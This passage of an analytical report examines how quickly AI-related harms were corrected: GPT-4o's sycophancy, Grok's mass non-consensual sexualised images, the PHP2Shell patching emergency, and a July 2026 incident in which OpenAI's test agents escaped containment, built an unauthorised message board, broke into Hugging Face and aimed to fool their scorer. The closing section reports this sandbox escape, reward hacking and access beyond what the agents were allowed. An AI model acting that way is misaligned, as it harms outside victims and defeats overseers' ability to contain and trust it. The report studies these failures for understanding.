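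These are allegations, and they don't show that bringing the model back was a mistake. Most of the people who wanted it probably came to no harm, and taking away something people depend on can hurt them too. But OpenAI could learn from the protest only how attached its customers were. Someone with delusions that a chatbot encourages may well give it a thumbs-up and may be among the first to object when it disappears.

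Compensation takes longer than correction. OpenAI took five days to reverse the April update, but the parents sued 15 months after GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and more than four months after their son's death. Any damages would come later still.

### Sexualised images from Grok

Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, developed Grok, which people can use inside X or through a separate app and website. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Many used it to make sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent, and Grok posted the images on X.

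The best-known estimate of the volume comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, including 101 images of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the total, that is about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them of children.

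Because the sample is so large, the sampling error in the first figure is only about 1%. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" adds more uncertainty to the total than sampling does, and the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

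The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* used a narrower count and got a lower number. Reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million posts over nine days, or 41%, probably contained sexualised images of women, which is about 140 a minute. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the Center's estimate at 190 a minute.

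X knew about the problem within days. At the start of January, its safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X left the feature running, then restricted it to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it added technical limits on editing pictures of real people. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes these limits as applying to paid and unpaid users everywhere.

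The loop delay was therefore 11 days for the first restriction and 16 for the second. Most of it was decision delay, unlike in OpenAI's case. French lawmakers had taken the matter to prosecutors by 2 January, as itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports, and the British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, according to RTTNews. The company had the means to act throughout. Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, by the Center's estimate. At that rate, a correction as fast as OpenAI's first one would have come after fewer than a million images instead of three million.

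Virginia, which later sued Musk's companies, argues that the first restriction still let paying users make such images and "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia also alleges that X misled people about the later changes, because users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

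Grok's safety team may have had little capacity to respond. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites reports that the team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits over Grok

Governments could act quickly when they did not have to prove anything first. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, before X had added its technical limits. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) reports that some governments lifted their bans once safety measures were in place. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that X moved beyond the paid-only restriction under pressure from European regulators. Public officials therefore seem to have helped stop the behaviour on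 X, mostly through demands and threats in the first two weeks.

Formal enforcement has taken much longer. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, one week after first contacting X. It must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X reply before it reaches a final decision. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to block the service, but officials warned in January of a "high bar" for that (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*).

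In February Ofcom concluded that xAI, which made the model, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so only X remained under investigation (Digital Policy Alert). Later that month it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it was still gathering evidence then and had made no findings on whether X broke the law. The investigation's one practical result was that X immediately fixed a flaw Ofcom had noticed, which let some unverified accounts get past X's age checks for pornography. Ofcom said the flaw was not directly related to the Grok reports.

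The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, under the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle's study of X's three annual risk reports found that none of them assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item." The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. The Commission had fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, but IT-Online reports that the fine was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data.

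A Dutch court was faster. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered X and xAI to stop or pay €100,000 a day, up to a maximum of €10 million according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order protects people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives.

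| Correction of Grok | Date | Days after 29 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X restricts the feature to paying users | 9 January 2026 | 11 |
| Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | 10 and 11 January | 12 and 13 |
| X adds technical limits | 14 January | 16 |
| Dutch court orders X and xAI to stop | 26 March | 87 |
| Virginia and Oregon sue | 23 November | 329 |
| Ofcom reaches a decision | None by 14 October | More than 289 |
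| European Commission reaches a decision | None by 3 December | More than 339 |

Prosecutors and plaintiffs have also acted. French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February as part of a wider investigation, described in Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April, and in May the Paris prosecutor put investigating judges in charge of the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Baltimore sued in March, as Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images* notes. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, along with any profits from the violations. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child abuse material. xAI was then facing suits that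 blamed the company, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

The EU also added a rule to its AI Act that, since the start of December 2026, has banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the biggest websites offering such tools were still online when the ban took effect. Members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

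### Visible harms and working off switches

Defenders of self-correction can fairly claim both cases as partial successes. OpenAI reversed its update in five days, X imposed its main restrictions in just over two weeks, and no civilisation-wide disaster followed. Complaints, bad publicity and pressure from officials made both companies act without a new law or a judgment. Regulators' formal procedures are slower, but they serve mainly to establish guilt and set penalties, which takes time to do fairly.

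The objection is that both harms were easy to see and both companies could switch off the cause. The Grok case is a rough test of the first point, because the same company offered similar functions in public and in private. On X, where Grok posted its images for anyone to see, the main restrictions came after 16 days. Engadget reported that the separate app still produced such images after that. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported, citing a *Wired* investigation, that dozens of sexual images made without consent were still accessible on Grok's website and that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. The less public services got a slower and weaker correction, though visibility may not be the whole explanation, since Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI.

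GPT-4o's flattery was also noticed sooner than the dependence alleged in the lawsuits. The April update flattered people so crudely that they shared examples for amusement, and OpenAI had the evidence within a weekend. The alleged dependence developed over months of private conversations, and relatives often learned of it only afterwards. A slightly less sycophantic update might have drawn few complaints and stayed in use much longer, even if it did more harm in total.

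Correction also depended on who controlled the models. OpenAI and X each ran their models on their own systems and could change them for everyone at once. The websites that Mantzarlis found still online have many operators, so regulators have to pursue them one at a time. The problem on X also went beyond Grok. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes posts on the platform that advertised other tools of this kind, and says that X blocked research into the problem by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

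The two corrections, which came after five and 16 days, could prevent further harm but could not undo what had already happened. X can delete a post but not the copies that people have saved, and OpenAI could not take back advice that someone had followed.

Customer feedback also had a different fault in each case. GPT-4o put its own customers at risk, and some of them liked what was harming them. Grok mostly harmed people who weren't using the feature. They appeared in other people's pictures and had no subscription to cancel. The harm fell on outsiders, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of meatpacking and mining before regulation. Grok's maker had even advertised that it would answer questions other chatbots reject. Most of its large competitors had built in safeguards against sexualised images, according to Virginia, so competition did not push every company in the same direction.

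Liability may yet shift the cost onto Grok's owner, SpaceX. Before going public, the company estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. Having to pay that sum could make it more careful with its next release, if courts and regulators impose it before that release rather than a year or two afterwards.

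## Software flaws that AI finds faster than they can be fixed

OpenAI and X could each change a model for all its users at once, but no one can fix a flaw in widely used software that way. Its developers have to write a *patch*, a correction to the faulty code, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Until they do, anyone who knows about the flaw may be able to use it to break in. AI now finds such flaws quickly for both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends heavily on how long it takes to write and install patches.

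### Time to exploit and time to patch

*Time-to-exploit* is the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw, and it is negative if the attack comes first. *Time-to-patch* is the time from the release of a patch until a given share of the affected systems, often half, have installed it. When time-to-exploit is shorter than time-to-patch, attackers can use the flaw while most systems are still unpatched. Time-to-patch covers only the last part of the loop delay, because someone must first find the flaw and write the patch.

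Three companies publish the most useful data series. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, and VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, measure attacks. Verizon, a telecoms company, measures the repair of flaws that the US government lists as ones attackers are known to have exploited.

| Source | What it counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average days from patch to first known attack | 63 (2018–19), 44 (2020 to early 2021), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), about −7 (2025) |
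| VulnCheck | Share of newly exploited flaws attacked by the day of their publication | 27% (2023), 24% (2024), 29% (2025) |
| Verizon, 2024 report | Share of listed flaws still open in the organisations studied | 85% after 30 days, 47% after 60 days, 8% after a year |
| Verizon, 2026 report | Share of listed flaws that organisations repaired completely | 38% (2024), 26% (2025), with a median repair time of 43 days in 2025 |

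Mandiant's averages have fallen sharply, but a few extreme cases can change them a lot. The firm left 15 such cases out of its 2023 figure, and including them would have raised the average from 5 days to 47. A negative average means that attackers were already using many of the flaws before any patch existed, not that they had become faster at studying patches. VulnCheck's share, which a few extreme cases cannot distort, has barely moved in three years. Most of the decline in Mandiant's averages also came before 2024, at a time when AI systems could do little of this work on their own.

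Both attack series cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. For these flaws, the first attack typically comes before the patch or within days of it, while repair takes weeks or months. The companies study different sets of flaws, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a precise delay, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the different samples.

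Late patching still helps, because the first attack usually hits a few chosen victims, and a server patched in the third week is safe from an attack in the fourth. The harm from the delay depends on how fast attacks spread after the first one, which none of these series measures.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers issued emergency patches for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server without logging in. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the PHP flaws before servers were patched.

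| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit it |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases patches, and hundreds of websites go offline |
| 23–24 October | Attackers break into most of 24 firewalls |
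| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix |

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the underlying problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to attack it. The security team devised several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing software. The team worked by consensus, feared making the wrong choice, and stopped and restarted the work over many months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls this delay a "structural failure".

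The audit changed that within two weeks. Calif was working under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for auditing widely used software. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. From then on, the foundation treated the repair as its top security priority.

The plan was to give the patch to large hosting companies and software distributors under an embargo, then release it to everyone on 22 October. But the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* attributes the breach to someone who did not know about the embargo. Greig's (2026) *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* reports that Calif also published a demonstration video by mistake.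 The foundation said this sped up other people's attempts to build an attack, though none of the versions it saw that evening worked.

The PHP team moved the release up to 21 October and reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public, according to the notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026). Before the release, the software company Chainguard gave its customers a patched version, so attackers could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026) describes a developer submitting the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep.

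*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security company Malwarebytes on warnings to consider taking services offline until they could be patched. Companies and governments closed hundreds of websites that Wednesday. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access.

### Why the mass attack did not come

Time-to-exploit in this case depends on what counts as exploitation. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that a decoy server Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt on 17 October. That was four days before the flaw was disclosed, so counting attempts gives minus four days. The earliest known break-ins at real organisations came mostly on 23 and 24 October, which gives two or three days. No one had reported a successful mass attack by the end of October.

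By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's equipment had logged more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The busiest hour was that morning. The successes confirmed by then were on decoys, including 35 that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded on servers deliberately set up to make the attack easy. Another security firm had linked a breach at a European government agency to the flaws on 23 October, but withdrew the statement two days later.

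Greig (2026), *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported the first known victims on 29 October. The security firm Dream had found 24 compromised *firewalls*, devices that control traffic into a network. It attributed the attacks to a Chinese group that had used AI models, among other tools. The attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and narrowed them by country and software version to 240 targets. They built their attack for one product and combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to gain full control.

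This need for tailoring is the best explanation for why there has been no mass attack. Dozens of experts had told Greig's publication, The Record, that most attacks would have to be customised for each kind of target. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that no site running WordPress, the popular website software, had been compromised by 30 October. AI had not removed the difficulty in the first week. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said the whole industry was spending its AI budgets on the problem, but still answered "a firm 'No'" when asked whether reliable, indiscriminate attacks were happening.

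Secrecy also helped. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the embargo with getting patches to the companies that run the most servers before most attackers knew what to look for. Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, had working attacks and did not publish them. The analyst Adrian Sanabria said that none of the public versions seemed to work, and he called this luck that might not last. Trail of Bits's chief executive said his firm's version worked against ordinary server configurations, so a broad attack was feasible for a skilled team. Nobody can tell how much the difficulty of the attack helped and how much the embargo did, because both protected the same servers at the same time.

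The absence of reports is weaker evidence than it looks, since several days passed before anyone publicly described the firewall break-ins, and on 22 of the 24 devices the attackers had only left themselves a way back in. Patching the original flaw does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Dream found that the attackers had obtained passwords and private keys for a network that appeared to belong to a body affiliated with the US government, and that they probably still had access.

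### The steps that AI shortened

The clearest gain was in detection. People had known about one flaw's underlying cause since 2024 without finding a practical attack, but an AI-assisted audit found one in 12 days. On 11 August, two teams independently found the same flaw, which suggests that others could soon find it too. Whittaker thinks the people behind the attempt on 17 October had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. AI therefore helps defenders find flaws sooner, but it also shortens the time they can count on those flaws staying secret.

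AI also indirectly shortened the decision. While the danger was theoretical, the security team could not agree on which drawback to accept. A demonstrated attack showed that the work was urgent. The team has since begun changing its procedures to allow decisions by majority, which might have saved more time than any tool if adopted earlier.

Repair and coordination then took 71 days, from 11 August to 21 October, although several people worked on it full time and eventually through weekends. The flaws were in parts of PHP that almost every web request uses, so a careless correction could have broken a large part of the web. The PHP Foundation says AI helps to check reports and group those with the same cause, but "a person makes every call and works on every patch". Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to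 reproduce the problem before giving a verdict.

AI has increased the number of reports those people must read. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Contact tracers in Uruguay similarly used most of their capacity following uninfected people. Whittaker notes that PHP's bug reports are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same.

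Installation speed varied most. Eser Deniz secured over 300 websites within 24 hours, using a ready-made list of each server's PHP version and software that could update the servers automatically. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) promotes the inventory tool that made the list, but the advantage is plausible. Operators without a list spent the day finding out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

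| Step in the PHP repair | Time | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a practical attack | 12 days from the start of Calif's audit | Researchers using AI |
| Making the repair the top priority | At once, after about two years of hesitation | Proof that an attack worked |
| Writing, testing and coordinating the patch | 71 days | A small group of specialists |
| Installing it with an inventory and automatic updates | About a day for Deniz's sites | Software prepared in advance |
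| Installing it everywhere else | Months, or never | Thousands of separate owners |

The largest obstacle, shown in the last row, is that many systems may never be patched. An analysis cited by Greig found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them used versions that the PHP project no longer supports, and many others did not reveal their version. The networking company Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and office equipment whose owners may not know it is there. Finding flaws faster does not protect a device that nobody maintains, and it may put that device in more danger, because attackers can use each published patch to locate the flaw.

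### Giving defenders a head start

In 2026 the developers of the strongest models began to let defenders use them before everyone else. The largest effort started in April, when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also offered $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI instead offered models with fewer restrictions on security work to people who could prove they were defenders.

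PHP received help from both companies. Earlier in the year, its foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, a group that funds open-source security, to scan the code with Mythos. The foundation later added an OpenAI tool for checking reports and attacks, along with Calif's audit.

A head start is useful only if defenders can repair what they find before others find it too. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. An update in May gave a fuller count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. People had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious:

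- 1,587 of them, or 91%, were real flaws.
- 1,094 of them, or 62%, were as serious as the model had judged.
- Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers.
- The maintainers had patched 75 of those 530.

Many of the reports were only weeks old, and maintainers customarily have about 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so the last number is not a failure rate. But the numbers do show a backlog at the stages that depend on people. The model had produced thousands of further findings that no person had yet checked, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Discovery had outgrown corrective capacity, in the sense used for fire brigades and contact tracers.

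Narayanan and Kapoor hope that automated tools for finding flaws will help defenders more than attackers. Defenders have one lasting advantage, since a patch permanently removes a flaw from every system that installs it. If old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, defenders could fix most of them in a few years of hard work. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and can skip the steps that take defenders longest, such as preserving compatibility, consulting distributors and persuading a hospital to restart its servers. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and AI now helps them write far more code.

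The flaws found in PHP in the autumn suggest that the stock of undiscovered flaws is not yet running low. Two days after the October release, another serious flaw became public. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that PHP issued no emergency patch and was still preparing a patch in mid-November. On 19 November, PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October patch had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

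### When the correction does the damage

Speeding up a repair usually means leaving less time to test it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to help their computers recognise new kinds of attack. The update was faulty and made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

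Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed could no longer start normally and download a correction. The damage had spread at machine speed, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Although CrowdStrike knew what was wrong within hours and wanted to fix it, it needed ten days to get about 99% of its customers' Windows machines back online.

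CrowdStrike had built this channel for speed. It tested such updates less thoroughly than full software releases and sent them to everyone at once, and an error in its automatic checks let the faulty one through. The company has since begun releasing them in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If a random 1% of those 8.5 million computers had received the update first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the problem would have been obvious within minutes. Holding back the other 99% for an hour would have added very little risk, because attackers rarely strike that soon after a new method appears.

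CrowdStrike's correction was itself wrong, like Knight Capital's when it removed the good code from its working servers, so it was not overshoot in the strict sense. But it shows why the advice to shorten every delay has a limit. Some delay is time spent on checks, and a security company that removes those checks can cause harm itself.

The pressure to skip those checks grew in 2026. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected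 or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. The outages are therefore poor evidence of a wave of failures caused by hasty patching, although an official explained one of them that way.

The PHP shutdowns come closer to a true overreaction. Operators reacted on 21 October to a leak, a video and rumours of working attacks, and within a week it was clear that the flaws were much harder to exploit than most people had feared. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Shutting down was still reasonable for operators who could not patch within hours, since they had no way to know that the attack would need so much tailoring. They could reopen a website after an afternoon, but they could not undo the theft of passwords and keys.

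A more harmful effect may come later, because operators who closed their sites in October and then saw no mass attack have a reason to react less strongly next time, when the flaw may be easier to use. The experience could also lead them to install patches automatically without testing, which would speed up the installation of bad patches as well as good ones. Installing patches in stages avoids the worst of both outcomes if attackers leave enough time. In October, at least two days passed between the patch and the first known break-ins at real organisations, which was enough time to try the patch on a few servers before installing it on the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw widely when the patch appears, every hour of testing leaves the remaining servers open to attack.

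## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

AI agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face that had heightened fears about PHP, though nobody had told them to attack. Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and took control of some of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended.

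OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each exercise, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing this, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, most of the activity came from a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, played a smaller part. Of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Some of those 198 may be impossible.

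### Two months of warnings

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a message asking other agents for it, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. More agents found the message and added their own, which created an unauthorised message board. On 26 May, agents used an internal software service to get onto the internet without permission. At about that time, a team inside OpenAI noticed some of this internet access and an agent using the message board.

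A monitoring tool raised the next warning on 27 June. Responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had gained administrator control of the internal service the day before and kept it for more than a week.

The agents lost it because they overloaded the service, which crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. They cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders of the response did not know about the board or what it meant. Tests resumed on 7 July.

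At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The responders had fixed a software flaw but had not changed how the agents behaved, and an agent that searches for flaws may find another. The research model had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that the model had earned rewards for getting around restrictions.

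### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed, as Fortune (2026) reported. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping from the test environment |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
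| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Entering the internal network and code store |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and removing traces |

Accounts of the attack's length differ because the agents spent most of the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems. *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's figure of roughly two and a half days inside them.

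The agents took the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, part of which they placed in public datasets. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday.

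The number of actions rose almost sevenfold from Friday to Saturday. If that growth was exponential, the number doubled about every nine hours, and a corrector who responded only to the latest reports would have needed a loop delay below about 12.5 hours to contain it. Hugging Face took about 60 hours. But activity fell by half on Sunday, even though the attack should have been far out of control by Monday according to the equation for a growing harm.

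The best explanation comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety laboratory Redwood Research. They found that by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at once around the start of Sunday, and the investigators don't know why. By that morning, the runs of every main coordinator they had identified were over. The remaining agents had also learned little that was useful to them. The attack therefore lost most of its force before Hugging Face shut it out.

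Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

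AI agents also sped up the investigation, letting Hugging Face staff analyse the attackers' log in hours instead of the usual days. Staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had switched off similar safeguards for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

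### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose model had carried it out. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.)

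Agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal systems at the time. On 19 July they set off a security alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research servers. Three minutes before the first stop, one agent solved the exercise it was supposed to be working on.

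The connection to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The company replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

OpenAI's first public account was misleading. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", directly after describing the break-in at Hugging Face. According to its August account, the team had discovered later activity on OpenAI's own systems and learned a day later that it was connected to the break-in. The July statement did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion there.

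The statement also described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that they had a way to produce the required answers for every exercise within four hours. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August gives largely the same account, though its technical report of the same day still emphasises the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

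### Delays for the victim, the developer and the public

| Who | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First secrets taken, 11 July | Agents cut off, 13 July | About 2.5 days |
| OpenAI, first repair | Unauthorised internet access, 26 May | Service taken offline, 5 July | 40 days |
| OpenAI, after the repair failed | Internet access regained, 8 July | First runs stopped, 19 July | 11.7 days |
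| OpenAI, learning of the break-in | First secrets taken, 11 July | Link to Hugging Face found, 20 July | 9 days |
| Public, learning of the attack | First secrets taken, 11 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 5 days |
| Public, learning who was responsible | First secrets taken, 11 July | OpenAI's statement, 21 July | 10 days |
| Public, learning of the warnings in May | Unauthorised internet access, 26 May | Black Hat talk, 5 August | 71 days |

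After the failed repair, detection accounted for about 98% of OpenAI's loop delay. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, OpenAI had a working off switch throughout but did not know it needed to use it. It first used the switch six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, too late to make any difference there.

The shutdown took longer than the first stop suggests. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. It then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt every run of a given type, which might have made the 19 July response much quicker.

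The public could not correct anything while the attack was under way. On 24 July, according to Fortune, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no release date. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline first. noze dates that timeline to 27 July, while *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates it to 29 July. OpenAI's report followed on 26 August. Customers, lawmakers and courts could respond to OpenAI's conduct only once they had these accounts.

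### Why the early warnings were not enough

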